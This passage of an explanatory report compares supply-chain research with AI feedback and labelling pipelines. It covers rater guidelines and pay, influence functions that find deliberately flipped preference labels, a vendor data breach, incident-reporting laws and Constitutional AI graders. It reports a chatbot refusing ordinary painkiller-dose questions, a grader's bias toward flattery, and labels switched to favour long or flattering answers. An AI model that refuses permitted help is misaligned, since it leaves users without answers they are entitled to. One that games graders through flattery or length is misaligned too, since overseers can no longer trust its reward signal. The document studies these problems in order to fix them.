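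Stale labels can also cause overcorrection, because a preference label records which answer is better but not how far the model is from the target. Suppose the lab wants 80% of medical answers to be direct, and each round of training on the old labels multiplies the odds of a direct answer by four. If every round starts from the previous model, the share rises from 10% to 31%, then 64%, then 88%. The third round overshoots the target, though nobody asked for a stronger correction. The lab can avoid this by recording which model version wrote each answer and measuring how far the current model is from the target before reusing the labels.

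Lambert points out that people's preferences also drift, both during and after labelling, so labels can become outdated even if the model stays the same. A lab can check for this by having its current raters judge a few hundred old comparisons, and judge some recent ones twice to measure how much disagreement is normal. If they disagree with the old labels much more often than with their own recent ones, either preferences have changed or the current raters apply a different standard.

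## What information sharing achieved in supply chains

Firms have tried several remedies for delay and overcorrection in supply chains over the decades. The evidence is strongest for shorter lead times and smaller batches. Showing suppliers what customers buy also helps, but the benefit varies a lot between products and between studies. Forecasts that buyers pass to suppliers are the least reliable kind of shared information, because buyers often have a reason to exaggerate.

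The best-known comparison is *Supply Chain Inventory Management and the Value of Shared Information* (Cachon and Fisher, 2000), which models one supplier serving several identical retailers. Customers' purchases vary randomly around a fixed average, and the chain pays for holding stock and for filling orders late. The paper compares a traditional policy, in which the supplier sees only the retailers' orders, with one in which it also uses data on their sales and stock.

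| Change | Average saving in supply chain costs | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing demand and inventory data | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| Upper limit for any use of the shared data | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Cutting lead times nearly in half | 21% | – |
| Cutting batches in half | 22% | – |

The upper limit on savings from sharing shows that using the data more cleverly wouldn't have helped much. Faster deliveries and smaller batches each saved about ten times as much as sharing.

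Cachon and Fisher had expected to find large benefits from sharing information, according to a press release from INFORMS (2000), the society that publishes their journal. They suggest that the supplier already learns most of what it needs to know from orders. Suppose a shop sells about 100 packs of nappies a week and orders 400 more whenever its stock falls to 300. Its sales figures matter most to the supplier when stock is close to 300, but by then the shop is about to place an order anyway.

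This argument works best for groceries and other products that stay on the market for a long time, whose average sales everyone knows from experience. INFORMS reports that sharing should still be valuable for fashion, toys and pop music, where demand is hard to predict. The model includes only the costs of stock and late orders, so it doesn't show whether halving a lead time is worth the expense.

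INFORMS reports that the pasta maker Barilla cut its lead time from more than a week to two days, and that the Texas grocery chain H.E.B. cut its lead time by six to ten days. Speed can also help with unpredictable products. World Company, a Japanese clothing manufacturer, could design, make and deliver an item to shops in three weeks, so it had less need to guess what people would want next season.

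### Working out sales from orders

Researchers have also disagreed about how much a supplier can learn from orders alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2013) summarise the dispute in *The bullwhip effect under different information-sharing settings*. In 2000, Lee, So and Tang calculated that shared sales data could be very valuable, especially when high sales one week make high sales likely the next. However, they assumed that the supplier doesn't try to work out sales from the orders it receives. Raghunathan replied in 2001 that if the supplier can do this, seeing the actual sales adds little.

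The shop from the earlier forecasting example, where half of each surprise in sales carries over to the next week, shows how this works. Its order is about 1.94 times its newest sales minus 0.94 times the previous week's sales. A supplier that knows this rule can turn it around:

$$\text{newest sales} = \frac{\text{order} + 0.94 \times \text{previous week's sales}}{1.94}$$

If the shop sold 100 packs the week before and now orders 119, it must have sold about 110. Even if the supplier wrongly believes that the shop sold 90 packs the week before, it will estimate the newest sales at 105, and its error will roughly halve again each week.

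Knowing retail sales helps a supplier, whether the retailer shares them or the supplier infers them. Ma and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gaur, Giloni and Seshadri, in which sharing or inferring retail demand reduced the manufacturer's safety stock (the reserve it holds against surprises) by 16% on average. But a system for sharing sales adds nothing if the supplier can infer them for free.

### What managers' decisions hide

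The calculation only works if the shop follows its rule exactly. Cui, Allon and colleagues (2015), in *Information Sharing in Supply Chains*, tested whether real retailers do, using 126 weeks of records from a large American maker of drinks and snacks and one of its major retail customers. The retailer's planner aimed to keep enough stock for a fixed number of days, but often departed from this target, for example to fill a lorry or prepare for a weekend.

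Such decisions hide the sales from the supplier. Suppose the supplier again receives an order for 119 packs. If the shop sold 110, the next order should be about 100. If the shop sold only 100 and the manager added 19 packs to fill a lorry, the next order will probably be about 81, because the shop already has the extra packs. The supplier needs the sales figure to tell the two cases apart.

Cui and colleagues studied 14 juices and sports drinks that the retailer rarely sold at a discount. They forecast the retailer's orders one week ahead over the last 26 weeks, first from past orders alone and then with its sales data as well. Adding the sales data reduced the mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, for all 14 products. The reductions ranged from 7.1% to 81.1%, with a median of about 53%. Theories that assume strict rules had predicted no improvement for ten of the products.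 The manufacturer regarded a 10% improvement in accuracy as important and 30% as very significant.

The average percentage error fell from 56.45% to 33.36%. Two juices that had very small orders in a few weeks inflate both figures. Without them, the error fell from about 40% to 26%.

The retailer's ordering rule was about as useful for forecasting as its sales figures, but only when the rule allowed for the planner's departures from it. When these departures were ignored, forecasts that used shared data were worse than forecasts from orders alone. A supplier can therefore end up worse off with more data if it misunderstands how its customer makes decisions.

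These results measure forecast errors, while the 2.2% saving in Cachon and Fisher's model is in costs, so the two don't conflict. A firm's safety stock usually depends on the typical size of its forecast errors, which is the square root of the mean squared error. A 53% fall in mean squared error would therefore allow about 31% less safety stock, if nothing else changed, and holding safety stock accounts for only part of a chain's costs. The data also cover a single retailer, and the 14 products made up only 20% of its order volume.

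Cui and colleagues mention a larger example, GlobalNetXchange, a consortium of more than 30 trading partners. It reported 5–20% lower inventory costs after its members began to plan, forecast and restock together. Because the members did more than share data, the figure doesn't show how much sharing alone achieved.

Shared data also has to arrive early enough for the supplier to act on it. Bray and Mendelson estimated that, among the firms in their sample, about 30% of the amplification came from changes in demand that firms could see more than nine months ahead, and 51% came from changes with less than three months' notice. They argue that sharing works better for changes that firms see early. For late changes, a firm can instead fix its orders for the coming quarter so that its suppliers don't face last-minute changes.

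### Shared data in the beer game

In real companies, new data systems usually arrive with other changes, but the beer game lets researchers change only what the players can see. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, used a version in which customers buy zero to eight cases a week, with every number equally likely. All players knew this, so they had no reason to update their forecasts.

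Eleven teams of four students played a version in which each student could see only their own stock. Another 11 teams could see everyone's stock on a chart updated every week. The table shows the average variance of their orders. The variance of customer demand was 5.33.

| Player | Own stock visible | Everyone's stock visible | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.73 | 10.13 | 5.6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.56 | 16.98 | 8.5% |
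| Distributor | 47.83 | 23.18 | 51.5% |
| Factory | 57.95 | 36.37 | 37.2% |

Nearly all the benefit went to the distributor and the factory, the players furthest from the customer. They could see when the shops were running low and prepare for larger orders. But the factory's orders still varied almost seven times as much as customer demand, down from 11 times before.

Even with a chart showing everyone's stock, 42 of the 44 players still made the mistake Sterman had found, giving less weight to beer on order than to beer in their warehouse. Croson and Donohue suggest that the shared data helped upstream players cope when others made this mistake. They therefore advise firms to share shops' stock levels first, because telling shops about the factory's stock seems to achieve less.

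A later attempt to repeat the result only partly succeeded. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes new experiments with 260 students in Texas and 224 in Wisconsin. With shared stock data, the median variance of players' orders was 14% lower in Texas and 36% lower in Wisconsin, compared with 24% in the original experiment. Only the Wisconsin result was statistically significant (p = 0.048, against 0.221 in Texas). A few players at both universities ordered so wildly that the averages are almost meaningless. Sharing stock data probably helps, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the original table suggests.

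Sharing data on customers' purchases has also had mixed results. *Impact of POS Data Sharing on Supply Chain Management* (Croson and Donohue, 2003) found that it made upstream players' orders vary less when demand was stable and everyone knew its pattern. *Supply Chain Decision Making* (Steckel, Gupta and Banerji, 2004) found that faster ordering and delivery improved performance, but sharing sales data didn't always help. When demand rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, the sales figures could distract upstream players from the orders they had received and the beer already on its way.

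A supplier should use sales data alongside the orders it receives. In the three-stage model of Ma and colleagues, wholesalers and manufacturers always did better using both orders and customer demand than using customer demand alone. This makes sense because a supplier has to deliver what the next firm orders, even if that firm has misjudged its own customers' demand.

Orders can be unstable even when everyone in the supply chain knows what demand will be. In *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman analysed a beer game in which customers bought four cases every week and all the players knew this from the start. The players' orders still fluctuated, and the fluctuations grew along the chain.

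Experiments with AI agents have produced conflicting results. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reports that agents built on advanced reasoning models overcame the bullwhip effect in the beer game. In some versions, a central coordinator sent the agents selected data, but each agent still placed its own orders (*Can GenAI agents manage a supply chain?*, INFORMS forum post, 2025). Long and colleagues credit careful data sharing along with the choice of model, its instructions and its guardrails, so it is unclear how much the sharing contributed.

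In *MANGO Arena* (2026), three AI models had a message board and used it mostly to tell each other about their orders, stock and forecasts. Amplification still increased further up the chain. The retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a simple stock-target rule. One retailer ordered nothing for a week or two and then 18 or 24 cases at once, although large orders saved it no money. The messages didn't stop the agents from ordering in bursts, though the figures don't show whether they would have done worse without the board.

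### When buyers exaggerate

A buyer's forecast is harder to check than sales records and stock counts, which describe what has already happened. The buyer may gain by inflating the forecast, because it loses sales if the supplier builds too little capacity, while the supplier pays for any excess.

Özer, Zheng and Chen turned this conflict into a laboratory game in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). In the version with the most expensive capacity and the least certain demand, the supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity and sells each unit to the buyer for 75, who resells it for 100. Only the buyer knows the forecast, which is between 100 and 400 units, and actual demand can be up to 75 units higher or lower. The buyer reports a forecast to the supplier and can lie without penalty. The supplier then decides how much capacity to build.

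Buyers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers who received higher reports built more. Standard game theory predicts that the reports would be worthless, because every buyer would exaggerate and suppliers would ignore them. In this version, a supplier without any information would maximise its average profit by building about 159 units every time.

*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider and Keppler, 2023) confirmed this with 44 people in Michigan and 46 at Cornell. Participants changed partners at random and stayed anonymous, so a buyer couldn't earn a reputation for honesty. The next table uses the straight lines the researchers fitted to the Cornell data. Its last column shows the most profitable capacity for a supplier that knew the true forecast.

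| True forecast | Buyer's report | Supplier's capacity | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 156 | 55 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 |
| 400 | 395 | 287 | 355 |

Buyers with poor forecasts exaggerated the most, perhaps because those with the best forecasts had little room to go higher. Suppliers allowed for exaggeration and built fairly close to the best capacity when the forecast was average, but they built nearly three times too much when it was poor and about a fifth too little when it was excellent. A 100-unit rise in the true forecast increased capacity by only about 44 units, a gain of 0.44, and the Michigan result was almost the same. Trust preserved some of the forecast information, but suppliers couldn't recover the rest by allowing for exaggeration.

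This problem has also occurred outside the laboratory. Bray and Mendelson cite two studies of the semiconductor industry, from 2005 and 2007, that found that gaming between customers and producers caused inefficiency.

Timing may make buyers more honest. In the model in *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain*, buyers share forecasts truthfully only if they do so before the supplier has set both its capacity and its price. This is presumably because an inflated forecast could then also raise the price. *Credible Cheap-Talk Communication of Private Demand Information* reports that some firms now share how uncertain their forecast is as well as the forecast itself.

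### Which conditions resemble feedback work

These studies apply most directly to a lab's orders for labels. They don't measure whether a rater would judge medical answers better after reading the user's complaint. Three features of feedback work affect how much a lab and its vendors could gain from sharing data.

A lab's needs are less predictable than grocery sales, since they can end when a new model comes out. A vendor could therefore probably gain more than the 2.2% saving from seeing the lab's plans or its users' complaints. But in the experiment by Steckel and colleagues, sales data distracted players when demand changed constantly. Similarly, a vendor that saw complaints about refusals rise might start recruiting pharmacists just as the lab fixed the problem with a new instruction to the model.

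People also use their own judgement at every handoff, as the drinks retailer's planner did. When a lab orders 5,000 comparisons, the vendor can't tell whether users are complaining more, the lab wants extra data before a launch, or a manager has money to spend before the quarter ends. The next order is likely to be different in each case, which makes Raghunathan's argument that orders already reveal demand hard to apply to labs. To predict orders, the vendor would probably need to know how the lab turns complaints into orders, as well as the complaint figures themselves.

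Finally, many reports in a feedback path are easy to exaggerate and hard to check. A product team that wants its problem fixed first can call it urgent, much as a buyer can inflate a forecast to secure capacity. A vendor can tell a lab that its raters understand the guidelines. A parts supplier eventually learns how much the buyer orders, but the lab may never discover that the vendor was wrong unless it tests the raters itself. If a data lead responds by discounting every urgent request equally, the experiments suggest that minor problems will probably get too much work and serious ones too little.

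## Shortening the path while keeping vendors and raters

A lab can shorten the feedback path without dropping its vendors. In the painkiller example, vendors account for only four of the 19 weeks, and much of what users meant is lost before the guidelines reach them. The most useful changes are to how the lab writes, tests and explains its orders. IBM's study is relevant to several of these changes, but its researchers made many changes together, so it can't show how much each one helped.

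### Questions that reach the guideline authors

When questions have to go through a weekly meeting with an intermediary, as they did for IBM's external raters, the average delay is half a week. In that time, a rater who judges 40 comparisons a day will finish about 100 while guessing at the answer.

A lab can instead open a shared channel where a named guideline author answers raters' questions within a working day. Every rater on the project should see each answer, because private replies will gradually give raters different standards. The author should also add each answer to the next version of the guidelines. The judgments of OpenAI's raters moved much closer to those of its researchers after the company set up a chat room in 2020, though it made other changes too.

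The main drawback is the staff time required. If 200 raters each ask one question a week and an answer takes ten minutes, the author needs about 33 hours a week. The vendor can group duplicates, as long as the author can still read the originals. Authors may also teach raters their own tastes. If the lab wants to learn what the public prefers, the author should explain the question without hinting at the answer.

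Some raters won't ask, so the labelling tool should also have a button for unclear instructions. It needs to be separate from a button for ties, which are common. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rechecked 100 random comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and judged 18 to be ties.

Suppose the painkiller guidelines don't mention children, and 200 of the 5,000 comparisons involve a child's dose. If raters have to choose an answer, the lab receives 200 labels that look like all the others. With the extra button, the lab could see a cluster of complaints about children's doses on the first day.

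The button will fail if pressing it costs raters money, so the lab should pay for flagged tasks as usual. Raters could also use it to skip hard tasks, so the lab should check a sample of the flagged ones. The flags should go straight to the lab, because a vendor may worry that they make its raters look poorly trained.

### Testing guidelines in-house

A few in-house raters can find many of the gaps in the guidelines before the vendor starts. At IBM, a slide deck was enough for the in-house raters, who could also ask the researchers questions. The external raters needed fuller materials, so the researchers made them video tutorials. In-house raters can therefore succeed with guidelines that would fail with external raters. To test the guidelines realistically, the lab should have its raters judge the first 50 or so comparisons without asking for help.

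The testers should also resemble the vendor's raters. IBM's in-house raters were mostly experienced, and six of the seven were over 60. Such a group may not notice that some instructions would confuse a beginner.

Rosenthal and colleagues also recommend having external raters write conversations and in-house raters review and repair them. Using the midpoints of their ranges, this takes about 54 minutes of in-house time per accepted conversation, compared with about two hours when the in-house group both writes and reviews it. The externally written conversations were also less demanding, with an average of 3.4 edited answers after repairs, compared with 7.3 for in-house ones. This division of labour would save less time with preference labels, because a reviewer can't repair a rater's choice and has to judge the comparison again.

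They also suggest giving vendors narrower tasks. External raters could write only opening questions that force the chatbot to ask for clarification, such as "What time does the park close?", and in-house raters could continue the conversation.

### Hints and comments inside the tool

A labelling tool can give raters some feedback immediately, without an intermediary. IBM's tool warned them about missing labels or too little variety in the passages they had chosen. One automatic check required at least $2(Q-1)$ different relevant passages for a conversation with $Q$ questions, so a five-question conversation needed eight.

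In a survey, raters estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how much the quality of their work would fall without these hints. The in-house raters' average was 4.29, but the external raters' was 2.88, even though they had fewer other ways to get help. Both groups valued the final checklist about equally, at 3.87 and 3.71. The external raters may have found the hints a nuisance because IBM paid them per accepted conversation, but the survey doesn't show this. A lab shouldn't assume that hints can replace a person who answers questions.

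Reviewers could also attach comments to a single question or answer. Rosenthal and colleagues believe this helped people see exactly what to fix, but they didn't compare it with general comments. In the painkiller project, a pharmacist could mark the sentence with the wrong dose, and the rater would see the correction the next day.

These features take engineering time to build, and raters can satisfy a check without improving their work, for example by adding passages they haven't read. A badly worded hint can also bias all the raters at once. For example, "this answer sounds more caring" steers them toward one answer, whereas "You haven't opened the official dosing advice" only points out a missing step.

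### Real questions from users

Raters who see only guidelines have to imagine the users. The lab could state the purpose of each task and attach a few anonymised examples. For the painkiller project, it might explain that people at home are asking about ordinary doses and being refused, then show eight such questions and three that the model should refuse. Without those three, raters might conclude that the lab wants no refusals.

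IBM gave both groups worked examples of how to make a dull conversation harder, but it changed too many other things at the same time to show whether the examples helped. A lab that wants to know whether users' questions help should try them in some teams first. Somebody has to select the examples and check them for private details. Vivid examples can also distract raters from the written rules, so the lab should replace them regularly and draw them from ordinary conversations as well as complaints.

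### Small batches and steady orders

In Cachon and Fisher's supply chain model, halving batch sizes cut costs about ten times as much as sharing data did. In labelling, small batches also limit the damage from a bad guideline. After only 86 conversations in its pilot, IBM found that raters were making the conversations too easy, and it found this before the main phase, which produced more than 900.

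A simple calculation shows how small a batch should be. Suppose the lab needs $N$ labels in batches of $b$. Each batch has a fixed cost $K$ for a pilot and checks, each label costs $c$, and the lab expects $F$ guideline mistakes, each of which spoils one batch before anyone notices. The fixed costs and the waste add up to

$$\frac{KN}{b} + Fcb, \qquad \text{which is lowest when } b = \sqrt{\frac{KN}{Fc}}$$

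In an example with invented prices, 5,000 labels cost $10 each, each batch adds $1,000, and two mistakes are expected. The best batch size is then 500, and checks and spoiled labels cost $20,000 in total. Batches of 100 would cost $52,000, mostly for checks, and a single batch of 5,000 would cost $51,000 if a mistake spoiled it. The calculation assumes that somebody checks each batch before the next one starts, because otherwise small batches only add costs.

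Steadier orders address a different fault, the sudden stops that scatter trained raters. When Musen ended, any workers who turned down the lower-paid project that Business Insider described took their experience with them. A lab can smooth its orders by moving only part of the way towards each week's need:

$$\text{order} = \text{last order} + \alpha\,(\text{need} - \text{last order})$$

If needs vary independently from week to week, the variance ratio is $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ratio is one third, so typical swings shrink by about 42%.

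The disadvantage is a slower response. If the need jumps from 1,000 labels a week to 2,000 and stays there, the lab orders 1,500, then 1,750, then 1,875, and so on, and ends up about 1,000 labels short in total. When the need falls back, the lab buys about 1,000 too many. It could use the surplus to test draft guidelines or have raters rejudge old items. But if a new model has permanently ended the need, the lab should stop ordering and give the vendor as much notice as it can.

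### Paying for care

Better instructions won't help much if careful work lowers a rater's income. The lab pays for care but can't see how carefully the rater works, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Liu and colleagues model a rater who decides what share of tasks to do carefully, for whom care takes effort, and who dislikes uncertain pay.

The lab can observe only how often the rater agrees with an expert or with their own earlier answers. In the painkiller project, an expert could check judgements about doses. Tastes differ on tone, so for those judgements the lab could repeat items and check whether the rater gives the same answer.

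Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. One pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing a test. The other is linear, meaning pay rises in proportion to the share of checks the rater passes.

Suppose a vendor repeats 100 items and pays a bonus to raters who match their first answer on at least 90 of them. Suppose also that even careful people contradict themselves on 5% of items. A rater who is careful on 95% of tasks would then miss the bonus about 11% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% would get it about 16% of the time. Under a linear contract that pays $5 per consistent answer, one unlucky answer costs a rater only $5. But the more careful rater earns only about $34 more on average, so the rate has to be high enough to make care worthwhile.

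The model measures how far each contract falls short of the ideal case, in which the lab sees the rater's care directly. The table uses the paper's long-run formulas to show how this shortfall shrinks as the number of checks grows. Each column starts at 100%, so the table doesn't show which contract is better at 100 checks.

| Checked items | Shortfall with a bonus | Shortfall with linear pay |
|---|---|---|
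| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 20% | 6% |

As the number of checks grows, no other contract makes the shortfall from the ideal shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does. With a bonus, a large sum depends on a few answers near the pass mark, so the lab has to pay raters extra to accept that risk. If raters didn't mind risk, a suitable linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

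Liu and colleagues studied these contracts through theory and simulations based on public preference data, but didn't test them on paid raters. Their model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and earn full pay without reading anything, so a lab that pays for consistency still needs some expert checks. Since the vendor usually pays the raters, the lab also has to write the scheme into its contract with the vendor and check whether the money reaches the raters.

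### Tracing labels that move the model away from experts

Experts can't check every label, but a lab can estimate which ones most need checking. An influence function estimates how much the reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

$$\text{influence of label } i = -\,g_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_{\text{trusted}}$ describe how the errors on label $i$ and on the trusted set change as the model's parameters change, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training error. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

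Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons. In one version they switched 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Given one switched label and one untouched label, the method ranked the switched one as more harmful about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons. But when the trusted set for length came from a different dataset, the length result fell to 62%, so a lab probably needs experts to label examples from the same project.

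They then looked for mistakes in the original labels. Human checkers considered 13 of 100 random labels wrong. Of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful, they considered 47 wrong and 38 correct, and the other 15 were ties. A lab that automatically punished raters for flagged labels would therefore often punish them for good work.

It would be better to show raters some of their flagged labels and discuss why an expert might disagree. Min and colleagues explored this with two simulated labellers. Alice, the expert, labelled 432 pairs of answers, and Bob, the novice, labelled 8,218. The two labellers weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. An algorithm used the influence scores to adjust Bob's weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%.

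No human learned anything in this experiment. Alice and Bob also agreed on how correct or wordy each answer was and differed only in how much weight they gave these qualities, whereas real novices may miss a wrong dose. The computing time is modest. For 100,000 comparisons, preparation took about 11 hours and the final calculation about a minute and a half. However, the method treats the trusted set as correct, so if the experts dislike long answers for no good reason, it will flag raters who sensibly prefer them.

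### Sharing without exposing users or secrets

Several of these remedies give vendors and raters more information, which others could steal or leak. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the infected versions could collect passwords and access keys and were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

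The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan described reports that customers' datasets had leaked as unconfirmed. The Next Web reported that the breach may also have exposed labelling instructions and the criteria labs use to select data. A lawsuit alleges that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft.

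OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it investigated, but Meta paused its work with Mercor and presumably lost a source of labels immediately. A lab that relies on one vendor for an urgent topic should therefore have a second vendor that already knows the guidelines.

The hackers got in through software, and nothing public suggests that raters knew too much. Hiding a task's purpose from raters wouldn't have stopped the attack. Keeping fewer copies of sensitive material would help more. A lab can show users' questions in a tool it runs itself, delete them when the batch ends and give each vendor only the topics it works on. It can also tell raters who the users are without revealing when the next model will come out.

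Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Suppose a dentist from a small village asks whether she can take ibuprofen with lithium. The lab can leave out her job and village without affecting the answer. Leaving out the lithium too would protect her slightly better, but the pharmacist could no longer judge the drug interaction. Someone who understands the question should therefore check the anonymised version.

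Raters have privacy interests too. Lawsuits summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. An audit needs a code for each rater, but it rarely needs recordings of the rater's screen.

### A fast route for severe safety reports

Most complaints can wait for the next batch, but a few are too urgent. If a rater sees the chatbot helping someone plan an overdose, the report should go directly to a named person at the lab, or to a deputy on nights and holidays, instead of just being counted in a monthly refusal rate. The vendor should receive a copy but shouldn't be able to delay or block the report.

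The lab also needs a maximum delay, because an average can hide a very long one. If staff handle 99 reports in an hour each and leave one for 30 days, the average is only about eight hours.

US state laws already set fixed limits for the most serious incidents. Under California's SB 53, whose text is available on Counsel Stack, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. (An analysis by the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself, but the law counts from its discovery.)

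New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor explains that this period starts once the developer has determined that an incident occurred.

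These laws probably don't cover most harmful answers about medicines, but they show why it matters when a time limit starts. A report could sit with a vendor for three weeks before anyone at the lab discovers the problem or decides that it counts as an incident. A lab's own time limit should therefore start when the rater or user presses "send". For example, the lab could require someone to read every severe report within an hour and decide what to do within a day.

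The form should be short. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York's form will require the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A rater can supply the date and description, and the lab can determine the rest. Confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow such reports.

A fast route becomes slow if people use it for everything. A short list of examples, such as instructions for suicide or a credible threat against a named person, would help raters decide when to use it. The lab shouldn't punish honest false alarms, because a rater who fears losing work may keep quiet about a real emergency. To test the route, the lab can occasionally submit a mock report from a rater's account, including at weekends, and time the designated contact's response.

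## Removing steps: written rules and direct learning from users

In the painkiller example, finding pharmacists and collecting their labels took four of the 19 weeks. A lab can avoid that wait by having an AI model judge answers against the lab's written rules. It can also skip the rules and train directly on what users do. Companies already use both methods commercially, but both remove people who might have caught a mistake.

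### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed the best-known early AI grader. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harm, partly so that they could change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training had two stages. In the first, researchers gave a chatbot trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. After each answer, software picked a principle at random and prompted the model to criticise its answer and rewrite it. This cycle ran four times per prompt. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

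In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A grader model received both answers in a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen principle. The probability it gave each answer became the label, so it could show a 70–30 preference instead of just a winner. The researchers replaced human raters only for judgments of harm. They combined 182,831 AI labels about harm with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

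Workers from Surge AI also judged the finished models and found the new ones less harmful than models trained on human labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the comparison wasn't quite fair. The human labels were collected when Anthropic's instructions probably led workers to favour evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". By the time of the test, Anthropic wanted models to explain their refusals, and it told the judges to prefer answers that did. The result is good evidence that AI labels let a lab change its standard quickly, but weaker evidence that AI recognises harm better than people do.

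With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and limiting the grader's confidence both seemed to help. When the grader reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability near 100%, so Bai and colleagues kept its labels between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label trains the reward model to score the preferred answer 4.6 points higher, while a 60% label corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 points, so the cap reduces how much this stage amplifies the grader's preferences.

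### Teaching the model to reason from the rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches the chatbot itself to apply the rules as it answers. It was designed for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), developers give the model safety categories and the rules for each, and collect the reasoning it writes about them. They train the model on these examples, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour.

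Training teaches the model to recall the relevant rules, so the lab doesn't have to include all of them with every request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that strong reasoning models give safer answers when given the rules, but a complete rulebook makes every request very long. For the painkiller question, a trained model might reason that the user wants an ordinary dose, that the rules allow a direct answer and that nothing suggests an overdose.

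According to the survey, the method outperformed earlier ones and may suit policies that keep changing. Some later developers used a large "teacher" model to write the examples for a smaller "student" model. In the 2026 paper's tests, larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, so a lab that uses a smaller teacher to save money may pass more mistakes to the student.

### The rulebooks of 2026

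Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had published a new constitution for Claude. The previous one listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic believes that models will handle new situations better if they understand the reasons. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic also has more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice.

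OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Users can still ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

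Changing the text is much quicker than changing the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec usually describes behaviour the company expects to reach within three months. Training may lag behind the text, miss rare situations or accidentally teach the opposite of a rule. Even in October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully follow the Spec. With an AI grader, the other steps in the painkiller example would still take 15 weeks.

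Measured compliance has improved, though changes in the rules complicate the comparison. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May. It credited most of the gain to better training but said some might come from policy changes. Its March 2026 results also showed broad improvement, a small part of which came from testing older models against newer rules. For example, an old model might follow 80% of the old rules and 74% of the new ones, while its successor follows 86% of the new ones. Testing both on the new rules would show a 12-point gain, but six of those points would arise because the old model wasn't trained on those rules.

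### What an AI grader misses

Human experts can stay involved by writing rubrics, which an AI grader applies to thousands of answers. But an answer that meets every point in the pharmacist's rubric still gets full marks if it also wrongly says the drug is safe with any amount of alcohol. She can add a penalty for that mistake, but only if she thinks of it. If nothing penalises unnecessary warnings, training may produce answers that warn about everything.

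The grader also has its own biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in chatbot judges. When one model grades every answer, its bias affects all the labels. Using 16 principles made the reward model of Bai and colleagues more robust, presumably because an oddly worded principle affected only some of the labels, but using more principles can't remove a bias that the grader has under all of them.

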